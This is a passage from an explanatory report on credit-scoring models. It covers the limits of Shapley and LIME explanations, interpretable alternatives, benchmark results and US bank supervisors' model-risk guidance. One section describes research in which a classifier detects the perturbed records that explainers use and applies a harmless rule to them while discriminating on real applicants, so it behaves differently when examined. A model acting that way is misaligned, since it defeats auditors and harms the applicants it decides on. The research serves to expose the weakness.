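Tests of explanations don't settle the question either. One common test keeps only the features the explanation highlights and checks whether the prediction stays about the same. Another deletes those features and checks whether the prediction changes substantially. A third checks how well the explanation predicts the effect of small changes. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

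### A large share can point the wrong way

The applicant with two missed payments shows a more serious problem. The small network gives this person a default probability of 59.9%, with log-odds 0.9 higher than the reference applicant's. The Shapley values are 0.63 for missed payments, 0.33 for utilisation and −0.07 for the short history. A notice based on these values would list missed payments first.

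But if the credit bureau deleted one of the missed payments, the default probability would rise to 66.8%, the reversal described in the previous section. The Shapley value is positive because it averages over hybrid files, and in most of these, missed payments raise the risk. An unrestricted counterfactual search would expose the flaw, since two more missed payments would lower the default probability to 45% and get the applicant approved. Paying off the whole balance would not be enough for approval. A lender, however, would naturally restrict the search to sensible advice and so miss the reversal.

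*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result for methods with two properties. The first is that the values assigned to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. The second is that if the model has no interactions between inputs, each input gets the value it would have alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the applicant.

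A reviewer might use one of these values to decide whether slightly raising an input in the applicant's file raises or lowers the risk. Under the theorem, the guaranteed probability of recognising a rise plus the guaranteed probability of recognising a fall cannot exceed 1, the total a coin toss achieves. The proof keeps the model fixed near the applicant and changes it elsewhere, which can give the input any attribution value without changing its local effect. The theorem requires a flexible class of models, such as ordinary networks, and a baseline that extends beyond the applicant's neighbourhood.

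A guarantee has to cover every possible model, so the theorem leaves open whether the methods work on the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular data sets, including one on credit approval, and three image sets. They trained ten networks on each and compared the explanations of 20 examples with what happened when they changed one feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data.

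Linear models are an exception, because all these methods recover their behaviour exactly. Post-hoc explanations are therefore most dependable for linear models, which need them least.

The theorem shows that a reader can't safely infer from Shapley values what would happen if an input changed, which is what an applicant wants to know. It doesn't show that they are wrong as a way of dividing up a score. To find out what a change would do, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. If the model's output cannot change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 queries are enough to check, for each of ten features, whether a 5% change alters the output by more than 1%. The check never raises a false alarm and finds a real effect more than 90% of the time. A bank can easily run it, but an applicant who has only a refusal letter can't query the model.

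### Models built to deceive

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how a dishonest institution could exploit the altered copies of real records that both methods use. They trained a classifier to tell the copies from real records, then built a model that discriminated on real records but applied a harmless rule to the copies. LIME and SHAP would therefore mostly test the harmless rule, while real people would get the discriminatory decisions.

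The discriminatory rule used a single input: race for defendants, the white share of the population for communities, and gender for loan applicants. The table gives the share of test records for which the disguise kept this input from ranking as the most important, and the share of decisions that stayed the same under the version built to fool SHAP.

| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Decisions preserved (SHAP version) |
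|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime rates in US communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The version built to fool LIME preserved every decision. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool, and on the COMPAS and community data the success rate fell to about 70% when the harmless rule used two features instead of one. A model designed to fool LIME also failed against SHAP, so it helps an auditor to run both. An auditor who can read the code has a good chance of finding the switch to the harmless rule. These models were built for a demonstration and don't show that any lender has done this.

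### When the explainer has something to lose

Bordt and colleagues argue that an institution can get the explanation it prefers without a trick like this. They distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings. A developer debugging a model wants to know what is wrong with it, but a bank that has refused a loan may prefer an explanation the customer can't challenge. The bank can choose the explanation method and its settings, the reference data, and one of many equally accurate models, and each choice may be defensible on its own.

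In one of their experiments, on a diabetes data set, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for the two models. In another, on breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations for a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for the same type of classifier trained on random labels. An outsider who saw only the explanations might not notice that the second classifier had learned nothing useful.

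They also argue that an examiner gains nothing from the institution's explanations. To check that the explanations match the model, the examiner must be able to query it, and could then test its decisions for discrimination directly. The argument is persuasive for an examiner with query access, but it doesn't help a refused applicant, who needs a reason for one decision and usually can't query the model. It also overstates the difference between networks and scorecards, because the choice of reference applicant can change the leading reason even in a logistic regression. The remaining difference is that anyone with the scorecard can redo the calculation with another reference.

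### What defenders propose

One possible answer is to reduce the lender's discretion. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for refusal notices, which compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. They argue for a reference close to the approval line, because the applicant wants to know what separated refusal from approval. The procedure allows this, although its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every input.

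Even when refused applicants are compared only with people near the approval line, the main reason given for a refusal can depend on how those people are chosen. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* includes a simulation in which boosted trees refuse the riskiest 20% of applicants. It compares each refused applicant with 50 reference applicants just inside the approval line, chosen first at random and then for their similarity to the refused applicant. Changing how the references were chosen changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. With the same references, replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it for only 7%. The rule for choosing references mattered more than the model's errors, so a useful standard would have to specify that rule.

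Another proposal is to test explanations for stability. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) shows why such a test needs a baseline for noise. Patel trained a random forest on US census data to predict high incomes, then kept the model fixed and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) had already shown that this kind of routine data preparation can change SHAP explanations. To measure how much the explanations varied by chance, Patel explained the same 120 predictions repeatedly with different random seeds.

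With SHAP, the importance of age moved by more than this noise in all six versions of the experiment, compared with only two for LIME. As a share of the whole explanation, the change was also smaller with LIME in every version, although LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs. The ranking of features hardly changed with either method, and the top three typically stayed the same. These results are fairly reassuring for a lender that reports only the main reasons, but less so for an auditor who treats the size of an attribution as evidence of how much a protected characteristic matters.

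Stability also depends on the model and the explainer. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), a stability index for LIME on the German Credit data ranges from 0.64 to 0.79 across four tree-based models, with random forests the most stable. For a network trained on bank and home-equity data, *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) classifies both LIME and SHAP as highly unstable, while DeepLIFT, which traces contributions back through the network's layers, did much better. These tests can rule out an erratic method, but a stable explanation can still mislead, as with the Shapley value of 0.63 in the small network, which is the same every time it is computed.

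*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the network so that different explanation methods agree more. A lender would then not have to choose between conflicting reasons. But agreement doesn't prove that the reasons are right, especially when the network was trained to produce it.

Some defenders try to avoid impossible hybrid files by using conditional Shapley values, which replace the missing inputs with values found among people who resemble the applicant on the known ones. These values are hard to compute because they require an average for every combination of inputs. In *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, Richman and Wüthrich (2023) train a second network to estimate all these averages at once. They hide each input with probability one half and train the second network to predict the first network's output from the remaining inputs. Their example uses about 678,000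 French motor insurance records.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the conditional version can give a large value to an input the model never uses, because that input is correlated with one it does use. An applicant might then be told that their postcode counted against them when the model had no access to it. The ordinary version avoids this but relies on unrealistic files. An insurer studying patterns in its portfolio might reasonably prefer the conditional version, while a lender that must report which factors it used has a reason to prefer the ordinary one.

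Grouping related inputs avoids some of the problems that correlation causes. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* treats credit limit, balance and utilisation as one block, because any two of them determine the third. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this approach with proofs that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions of correlated inputs, and that attributions to groups can succeed. But grouping makes the explanation less specific. A borrower who hears that "revolving credit" was the problem still doesn't know whether to pay down the balance or ask for a higher limit.

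*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes that institutions publish a diagram, before any dispute arises, showing which causal routes from an attribute such as gender to a credit decision they consider legitimate. They would then attach a signed record to every decision, so that they couldn't pick a convenient explanation later. In a test on 2,000 synthetic applicants with built-in direct discrimination, the method found that gender changed 43% of decisions through forbidden routes. When the researchers left the direct route out of the diagram, the figure fell to 1.2% and the discrimination went undetected. The signature prevents later changes to the record, but someone still has to check the diagram.

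### Looking inside the network

All these methods work from a model's inputs and outputs, or from gradients that link the two. Another line of research examines the values a network computes in between and tries to establish what they represent. One basic tool is the probe, a simple classifier. A researcher runs many records through the network, saves the outputs of its hidden units, and trains the probe to predict some property from those outputs. A probe might recover applicants' sex from a credit network that never received it as an input. The auditor would know that the network carries this information, but not whether it affects any decision.

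A researcher can test what a hidden unit does by changing its value and observing the result. In the small network, setting unit 2 to zero raises the log-odds for the applicant with two missed payments from 0.4 to 1.2. It changes nothing for applicants whose unit 2 was already at zero. An auditor could list the borrowers for whom unit 2 is active and see that they all have missed payments and comparatively short histories. The auditor could then ask the lender why the network lowers the predicted risk of exactly these people. This method locates the flaw for every affected borrower at once, while a Shapley value hides it and a counterfactual reveals it for one person at a time.

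This is easy in the small network because it has only two hidden units. A larger network may spread one role across several units or give one unit several roles, so researchers also look for combinations of units that match something a person can name. The name is a hypothesis that they have to test by intervening again. Most of the evidence for white-box access comes from language and image models, where researchers often know what to look for, such as an object in a picture. But a hidden unit in a credit network may respond to a mixture of balances and dates that lenders have no word for. An auditor could measure the unit's effect on every decision and still be unable to state that mixture as a reason for refusal.

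## How much accuracy do deep networks add in credit scoring, and can interpretable models match them?

A lender that gives up a readable formula expects better predictions in return. Most credit models use an application table, with one row per applicant and one column per fact, such as income or missed payments. On these tables, deep networks trained only on a lender's own records have usually predicted little or no better than the best boosted trees. Newer methods, pretrained models for tables and transformers trained on raw transaction histories, have strengthened the case for networks.

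### Boosted trees and ordinary networks

In 2015 Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 classifiers on eight credit data sets, and their results became the field's reference point. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) summarises the finding as a consistent gain of 3 to 5 AUC points for ensembles, which combine many models. An AUC point is 0.01, so the ensembles correctly rank 30 to 50 more of every 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a repayer.

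Later studies of deep networks mostly favoured boosting. Schmitt (2022) found boosting generally preferable to deep learning on structured credit data, according to *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026). *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gunnarsson and colleagues (2021) argued deep learning could do more to help lenders use new kinds of data, such as text, than to improve predictions from the usual tables. The 2026 paper itself compares 33 methods on 14 loan datasets.

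They divided each data set into five parts and tested every method on each part in turn. The table gives average results for seven of the methods. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), so lower is better.

| Model | Type | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Pretrained network | 0.764 | 0.125 |
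| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 0.750 | 0.133 |
| T2G-Former | Network trained on the loan data only | 0.749 | 0.131 |
| Plain multilayer network | Network trained on the loan data only | 0.740 | 0.134 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 0.725 | 0.135 |
| Logistic regression | Classical | 0.715 | 0.144 |
| TabPFN, original version | Pretrained network | 0.703 | 0.143 |

CatBoost ranked 35 more pairs of borrowers per 1,000 correctly than logistic regression. None of the 15 networks trained only on the loan data ranked borrowers better than CatBoost, and one, TabNet, did slightly worse than logistic regression. A lender already using boosted trees would have had little reason to switch to one of these networks.

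Baesens and colleagues compared the best model from each family on fourteen data sets, and a rank test showed no significant difference between CatBoost, T2G-Former and logistic regression. Fourteen data sets are few for detecting differences this small.

The benchmark may also understate what a scorecard can do, because its logistic regression used standardised inputs instead of bins, which let the predicted risk rise in uneven steps. But bins don't always close the gap. Kanziga and colleagues used weight-of-evidence bins on a public data set of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, and logistic regression still trailed XGBoost by about 0.056.

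### Networks pretrained on other tables

TabPFN-3 belongs to a family of networks that developers train on a large collection of tables, many of them synthetic, until the networks can infer missing outcomes from labelled examples. A lender then gives the trained network its past loans with known outcomes, along with the new applicants, and the network returns default probabilities without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning, and language models do it when they learn a task from examples in a prompt.

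Pretrained models have improved quickly. The original TabPFN did worse than logistic regression in the benchmark, but TabPFN-3 ranked 15 more pairs per 1,000 correctly than CatBoost. TabPFN-3 used its default settings, while the researchers tuned CatBoost for each data set. Pretrained models had the best AUC in 57 of the 70 tests, and CatBoost did in 4.

TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost is still small. Baesens and colleagues estimate a 57% probability that its AUC is higher by more than 0.01 and a 43% probability that the two models are within 0.01 of each other.

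TabPFN-3's advantage was larger when data were scarce. With 750 loans, it had an AUC of 0.700, compared with 0.677 for CatBoost and 0.673 for logistic regression. With 30,000 loans, its lead over CatBoost fell to 0.009. In another experiment, the researchers removed defaults until only 0.25% of the loans were bad. TabPFN-3 scored 0.718, logistic regression 0.689 and CatBoost 0.683. TabPFN-3 could help lenders with new products, or with corporate loans that seldom default, although the researchers created the scarcity artificially from larger portfolios.

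TabPFN-3 also did well at predicting what share of a loan the lender loses after a default. It explained 54% of the variation in losses, compared with 49% for CatBoost and 34% for linear regression.

Its probabilities were less reliable than its rankings. It underestimated the default rate in all 14 data sets, by an average of 1.4 percentage points, while logistic regression's average error was about 0.1 points. This matters little to a lender that only ranks applicants, but a bank that uses the probabilities to estimate its losses would have to recalibrate them first.

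Pretrained models also change what a reviewer has to examine. The past loans the lender supplies are in effect part of the model, and replacing some of them can change an applicant's score even though the weights stay the same. The reviewer also has to ask whether a prediction reflects the lender's loans or a pattern from pretraining, which Baesens and colleagues treat as an open research question. They recommend that lenders keep versioned records of both the pretrained model and the procedure that selects the loans.

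### A test on one lender's loans

*Deep Learning in Credit Risk Assessment* (2026) compares models on unsecured personal loans from a large Indian non-bank lender. Its neural network has three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units. The researchers trained it on loans made in May and June 2025, tuned it on July's loans, and tested it on 16,412 loans from August, of which 638 defaulted.

The study mainly measures ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model identifies defaulters without flagging many good borrowers. A random ranking would score about 0.039, the share of loans that defaulted. Logistic regression scored 0.181 and the network 0.248. The network also had a 17.7% lower Brier score and 12.7% lower simulated credit losses than logistic regression.

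These gains over logistic regression are large, but the network's advantage over gradient boosting was only moderate, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. The data also cover just four months, too short a period to include an economic downturn. The study counts defaults within three months of the observation date, so the outcomes of June's loans were not complete until September, too late for a lender to train this model and use it on August's applicants.

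### Transaction histories

An application table summarises a customer's past in a few columns. A bank also holds the payment records behind those summaries, with dates, amounts and descriptions. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the digital bank Nubank used these records to replace a credit model.

The old model used boosted trees with 291 inputs. Some were summaries designed by analysts, such as average spending over a period, and others came from sources such as credit bureaus. The new model, nuFormer, combines those inputs with a transformer, a type of network that weighs the items in a sequence against one another. It represents each transaction as a short series of codes for the payment's direction, its amount (grouped into 21 ranges), its date, and the words of its description.

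The transformer first learns to predict the next code in customers' histories. It then trains together with a second network, which handles the 291 inputs, to predict whether a customer will be 65 days behind on a payment six months later. This final training used 203 million records.

The AUC of Nubank's new model was 1.25% higher than the old one's. Nubank gives only relative figures, but if the old AUC had been 0.75, the new one would be about 0.759. The new model would then rank about nine more pairs per 1,000 correctly, where each pair is one borrower who defaults and one who doesn't. The bank says this is three times the improvement it usually sees from a successful update. The gain held up over a further six months of data.

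Other experiments in the paper help separate the effect of the network from that of the data. A deep network that used only the 291 inputs improved on the boosted trees by 0.08%, so nearly all of the gain came from the transaction histories. Keeping boosted trees as the final model and adding the transformer's output to their inputs achieved a gain of 0.97%, more than three quarters of the total. In a smaller experiment, the transformer without the 291 inputs did worse than a model that used only those inputs.

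Keeping the trees would not have kept the model readable, because the transformer's output is a list of unnamed numbers. A reviewer can check what a handmade summary such as "average spending over three months" means and recompute it. Nubank found that it could drop 90% of the handmade summaries that the transformer had made redundant, with no loss of accuracy. This saves analysts work, but it removes inputs that a reviewer could have understood.

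Revolut, another digital bank, has trained a larger transformer. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes versions with up to a billion parameters, trained on 24 billion events from 26 million customer records, including payments, trades, messages and customers' movements within the app. The researchers hid parts of the records and trained the model to fill them in, then adapted it to credit scoring, fraud detection and other tasks. They report better results than Revolut's task-specific models but withhold the absolute figures as commercially sensitive. Outsiders can't compare its accuracy with the public benchmarks because of this secrecy, not because of the type of model.

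Payment companies are building similar systems. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on lending to businesses, describes a Visa model trained on six billion card transactions to predict each cardholder's next one.

### Text and links between borrowers

Deep networks also have an advantage with text, such as a loan officer's description of a small business, because a scorecard can use text only after someone has turned it into categories. Graph neural networks can also use the connections between borrowers. They combine each borrower's data with data from the people or firms linked to that borrower, and repeat the step to take in more distant connections. According to Baesens and colleagues, Óskarsdóttir and Bravo showed in 2021 that such connections can substantially improve predictions.

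These data make a credit score harder to contest, and a simpler model would not solve that problem. An applicant can dispute a missed payment in their own file, but may have no right to see or correct the file of a business partner whose default lowered their score.

### What lenders use

Logistic regression is still the usual choice in regulated lending, and boosted trees are the standard option for lenders that put accuracy first. *Deep Learning for Credit Risk Prediction* (Mienye, Esenogho and Modisane, 2026) reviews 140 studies that applied deep learning to credit risk and still calls logistic regression the cornerstone of the field. Schwartz and colleagues cite a European Banking Authority figure that 54% of European banks used AI to assess creditworthiness in November 2024, but the figure does not show how many of them used deep networks.

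Nubank is the clearest example of a lender that uses a deep network in production. It uses nuFormer to score all its customers in one market, more than 100 million people, and updates the scores daily. It also uses models of the same design for credit decisions in a second market and for other lending. Revolut reports only offline tests of its model, PRAGMA.

### The case against the trade

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that institutions should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. One reason Rudin gives is that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, once the data are properly prepared. Rudin had worked on applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and financial risk, and had found none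 that required a black box.

Predictive multiplicity supports this view, because if many different models predict about equally well, some of them are probably simple enough to read. But where risk depends on complicated interactions, all the best models may be complicated. A lender can find out only by looking for a simple model that predicts as well.

Rudin also argues that comparing models on a fixed data set misses the main benefit of a readable model. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Far larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and building better features. The most accurate models in the end were sparse ones with meaningful features.

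Another argument for simpler models is that they have fewer inputs to get wrong. Rudin points to a recidivism tool with more than 130 inputs. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, about 73% of completed forms will contain at least one error. With ten entries, the share falls to about 10%, and the person affected has a much shorter list to check.

In the 2026 benchmark, logistic regression was 0.035 behind CatBoost and 0.050 behind TabPFN-3, which counts against the simplest version of Rudin's position. But Rudin does not claim that an unrefined logistic regression will always be good enough, so the fairer test is whether more flexible but still readable models can close the gap.

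### Curves in place of coefficients

An explainable boosting machine replaces each coefficient in the lender's formula with a curve:

log-odds of default = constant + f₁(utilisation) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(years of history)

Training works like ordinary boosting, except that each small tree uses only one input. The procedure fits a tree to each input in turn and repeats the cycle thousands of times, so the trees for each input add up to a single curve. The model can also include terms for selected pairs of inputs, which a reviewer can inspect as coloured grids.

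In an invented example, the constant is −1.2, and the applicant gets 1.0 for using 80% of the available credit, 0.6 for one missed payment and 0.3 for a four-year history. These add up to log-odds of 0.7, as under the original formula. But the curves don't have to be straight, so a second missed payment might add only 0.2. If the curve turned downwards instead, a reviewer would see it immediately on the graph. The model is much like a scorecard in which the algorithm has chosen the bins and points.

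Schwartz and colleagues tested this method on loans from Lending Club, a former American peer-to-peer lending platform. They trained the models on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones. With all 87 features, the AUC was 0.674 for the explainable boosting machine, 0.669 for XGBoost and 0.665 for logistic regression.

They then ranked the features by their Shapley values in XGBoost and kept only the most important ones. Features beyond the first ten brought no substantial improvement, so the smaller model could drop 88.5% of the features and still match XGBoost. Using Shapley values this way is safer than using them to explain a refusal, because if the ranking is somewhat wrong, the lender will notice a fall in accuracy when it tests the smaller model.

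Including nine pairs of inputs improved the model's F1 score, a measure of how well it identifies defaulters, by only 0.4%. One pair implied that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans, which makes little financial sense. The researchers could see this on a graph. The results suggest that a lender could leave such pairs out with almost no loss in F1 score.

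### Short trees inside a logistic regression

Penalised logistic tree regression adds yes-or-no inputs from decision trees to a logistic regression. A tree with one split might add whether utilisation is above 60%. A tree with two splits might add whether the borrower has both utilisation of at most 60% and a missed payment. The model is still a weighted sum, with a coefficient for each original input and each added one.

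Because every pair of features can add a term, ten features produce up to 65 candidate terms and 87 features produce up to 3,915. The method therefore penalises the size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to zero. A reviewer can read the remaining terms as ordinary lines in a scorecard. In the Lending Club tests, however, the method was less accurate than both XGBoost and the explainable boosting machine.

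### Additive neural networks

A neural additive model has the same form as the explainable boosting machine, but each curve comes from a small neural network with one input. A reviewer can plot everything a one-input network does on a single graph, so it doesn't matter that its weights are as meaningless as those of any other network. Deep networks are thus opaque largely because of how they mix inputs. Baesens and colleagues cite research on additive networks and interpretable tree methods among examples of readable models that often lose little accuracy.

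### A scorecard with a correction

Lenders can also keep a scorecard and let boosted trees correct its errors. In the hybrid that Kanziga and colleagues tested, the correction counts most when the scorecard's probability is close to 50%. On the Taiwanese data, the hybrid matched XGBoost with an AUC of 0.776. A reviewer can see how much of each prediction comes from the scorecard. For example, if the scorecard gives 40% and the trees add 12 percentage points, the scorecard's share is 40/52, or 77%.

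The readable share may be smaller for some groups. In survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, rural respondents were 18 percentage points more likely than urban ones to fall into the most opaque category, and people with primary education or less were 32 points more likely than better-educated people. These models predicted who had a bank account, not who would default. As Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge, the measure tends to classify predictions as more opaque when the scorecard's probability is low, so part of the gap may reflect lower rates of account ownership.

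### Are the readable models really readable?

An additive model can still be long. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, counted more than 12,000 conditions that a reviewer would have to read to check the whole of an explainable boosting machine that diagnoses breast cancer from 30 inputs. The count exaggerates the difficulty, because a reviewer would look at 30 curves rather than read every condition. But checking those curves and the model's pairwise interactions is still much more work than checking a ten-line scorecard.

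These models also search automatically only for interactions between pairs of inputs, so they can miss effects that depend on three inputs together. Krishnamoorthy's alternative allows each input to appear in only one short tree, then fits a single logistic regression to the ends of all the branches. Krishnamoorthy tested it on 12 clinical data sets but not on credit data. Its accuracy was competitive, and it needed fewer conditions than the explainable boosting machine on every one of the data sets.

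Readable curves don't help much if the inputs are opaque. In the Lending Club study, the borrower's FICO score ranked first for logistic regression and XGBoost and second for the explainable boosting machine. A FICO score is the output of another company's proprietary model, so the ten-feature model shows exactly how much the score counts but not why a borrower has it. The feature list also includes an indicator for living in New York and another for a missing employment history. A reviewer could easily find these and ask the lender to justify them.

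### The cost of good features

Rudin's argument depends on meaningful features, which someone has to build. On the electrical grid project, the raw data included free-text repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1890s. A bank with Nubank's data would have to pay analysts to turn billions of transactions into readable summaries and keep revising them. TabPFN-3 saves a different kind of work, because it needs no tuning for each new portfolio.

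But Nubank had already done much of this work, and the transformer added 1.25% to a model that had good features. A bank could use the transformer as a research tool instead of a credit model. If analysts found a pattern in it that predicted default, such as a change in spending before a due date, they could try to define it as a new input to an interpretable model. Nubank's experiments don't show how much of the gain this would preserve.

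### Whose benchmarks?

Both sides can choose data sets that suit them. On the Lending Club data, XGBoost beat logistic regression by only 0.003, so an interpretable model had little extra accuracy to match. Schwartz and colleagues also did not tune their models extensively. A model that matches XGBoost may still trail the best boosted trees, since XGBoost was 0.024 behind CatBoost on average in the 2026 benchmark.

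Studies that favour deep networks often rely on small public data sets. Mienye and colleagues warn that results on the German Credit data, which has only 1,000 applicants, can change materially depending on how researchers split the data. Suppose researchers test a model on 200 of these applicants, 60 of them bad risks, and find an AUC of 0.78. The standard error is about 0.04, larger than the average gap between CatBoost and logistic regression. Comparing two models on the same applicants is more precise, but small differences are still hard to establish.

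Changes over time can matter more than the choice of model. Shoeibi and colleagues trained models on Lending Club loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016. The models ranked the later borrowers by risk about as well as the earlier ones, but the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, so the predicted probabilities no longer matched the outcomes. A single adjustment to the overall level of the predictions, which in a logistic regression means changing one constant, largely fixed this.

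The 2026 benchmark lacks the most important comparison, between deep networks and the strongest interpretable models. It includes no explainable boosting machine, penalised logistic tree regression or neural additive model. TabPFN-3 beats logistic regression by 0.050, but the benchmark doesn't show how much of that lead would remain against the best interpretable model. To find out, researchers would have to tune the interpretable models as carefully as CatBoost and test all the models on the same later loans.

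## What do bank supervisors accept as validation and documentation?

Even if a bank expects a network to predict defaults better, it has to show that it understands and can control the model. American bank supervisors issue guidance on the evidence a bank should hold about any model it relies on, but they do not prescribe a type of model for lending decisions. The 2011 guidance set out detailed expectations, and the agencies replaced it in April 2026 with a shorter, looser text.

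Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Federal Reserve covers bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) covers national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits, covers many of the remaining banks.

### The 2011 standard

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the earlier guidance, known as SR 11-7, in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter to banks from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, sets out its main points. A model can do harm if it contains errors, or if it is sound but a bank misuses it, for example by applying a scorecard built for credit cards to mortgages.

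Validation had three core elements. To assess conceptual soundness, validators examined the design and the evidence for the chosen methods and variables, and checked that the developers' judgement was consistent with published research and industry practice. For outcomes analysis, they compared predictions with what later happened, including in periods the developers had not used to build the model. Ongoing monitoring meant checking whether new products, customers or market conditions required a different model. Banks were supposed to review every model at least once a year.

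All of this depended on effective challenge by independent experts, which the letter tied to "incentives, competence, and influence".

The documentation had to be detailed enough for someone new to a model to learn how it works, what it mainly assumes and where its limits lie. This requirement is close to a definition of auditability.

The 2011 guidance did not rule out networks. If a bank could not use one of the main validation tools, perhaps for lack of data, it was supposed to tell senior management and consider compensating measures, such as restricting the model's use or also relying on other models. The OCC's 2021 booklet for examiners, *Model Risk Management*, listed credit underwriting among banks' uses of AI. It advised matching controls to the risk of the function the AI supports, whether or not the bank classified the AI as a model.

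### Where a network needs substitutes

A bank can get most of this evidence directly from a scorecard, but with a network it can get some directly and has to find substitutes for the rest.

| Step | Evidence from a scorecard | Evidence from a deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Sign, size and standard error of each coefficient | Retraining without a variable, built-in constraints, explanation methods, comparison with other models |
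| Outcomes analysis | Predicted and actual default rates | The same |
| Monitoring | Changes in each input, one at a time | Changes in each input and in combinations of inputs |
| Effective challenge | A credit officer can dispute a line in the points table | A specialist needs the training code and data |
| Documentation | The points table, with the reasons for the bins and the choice of data | Architecture, code, data, random seed, software, hardware and test results |

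Outcomes analysis carries over best to deep networks. Suppose a model gives 1,000 borrowers a default risk of 20% each. If their defaults are independent, the number of defaults should fall between about 175 and 225 in 95% of cases. If 240 default, the model has probably underestimated the risk, and a validator can tell this without knowing what kind of model it is.

A full back-test of a model that predicts default over twelve months takes at least twelve months. If the bank retrains the model every month, it will have replaced the first version a dozen times by the time that version's results are complete. Scorecards have the same problem, but a reviewer can compare two versions of a scorecard directly and see which points have changed. To compare two versions of a network, the reviewer has to run the same applicants through both and compare the predictions.

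Monitoring is simpler for a scorecard because its average score depends only on the average contribution of each input. Suppose every borrower uses 80% of the available credit. A fifth have two missed payments and the rest have none, and a fifth have four years of history and the rest have ten. The share with both missed payments and a short history then triples from 4% to 12%. Each problem still affects a fifth of borrowers, so a bank that monitored each input separately would not detect the change. The average log-odds under the lender's original formula stay the same, but under the small network with the reversal they fall by 0.064, because only this combination activates the unit that subtracts from the risk.

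Conceptual soundness is the hardest element to show for a deep network. A scorecard's developer can argue that borrowers who have used most of their credit have little left to absorb a shock, and then point to the coefficient that expresses this idea. A network has no such coefficient, so its developer can explain why the bank chose the inputs and architecture but can't directly explain why the trained network rates one applicant as riskier than another.

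A strict reading of the 2011 documentation standard might have excluded most networks, because even a complete description of the architecture and training would not let an outsider understand how the model arrives at its scores. On a looser reading, describing the procedure and its known limits was enough.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. A law firm's comparison of the two, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), describes the new text as more concise and more reliant on general principles. The main differences for a bank that wants to use a network are these:

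| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks for which it is most relevant | $1 billion or more in assets | Over $30 billion in assets |
| Conceptual soundness | Evidence for the design, methods and variables | Critical analysis of the design, with interpretability measures or benchmarking as possible alternatives to examining theory |
| Review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model and its use |
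| Independence | Validators generally have no role in development or use | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Documentation | Enough for an outsider to understand the model | "Adequate" |

The agencies kept the three elements of validation and the idea of effective challenge, and challengers still need enough independence to be objective. But the agencies dropped much of the detail. According to Orrick, the cuts included the passages on checking computer code and on analysing cases in which staff override a model.

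Accepting interpretability measures or benchmarking is a realistic concession to networks, but benchmarking is the better substitute. The small network treats the applicant with two missed payments as less risky than the same person with one. The Shapley value for missed payments is positive, at 0.63, so a validator who relied on it would see nothing wrong. Benchmarking would show a default probability of 59.9% from the network and 76.9% from the original formula, which would prompt a search for the cause.

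Benchmarking only works if the validator compares the models' predictions borrower by borrower, because averages can hide a disagreement between the models about a small group. It also helps if the benchmark is a readable model, because a second network trained on the same sparse data could have the same flaw. A bank that adopts a network therefore has a good reason to maintain a scorecard too.

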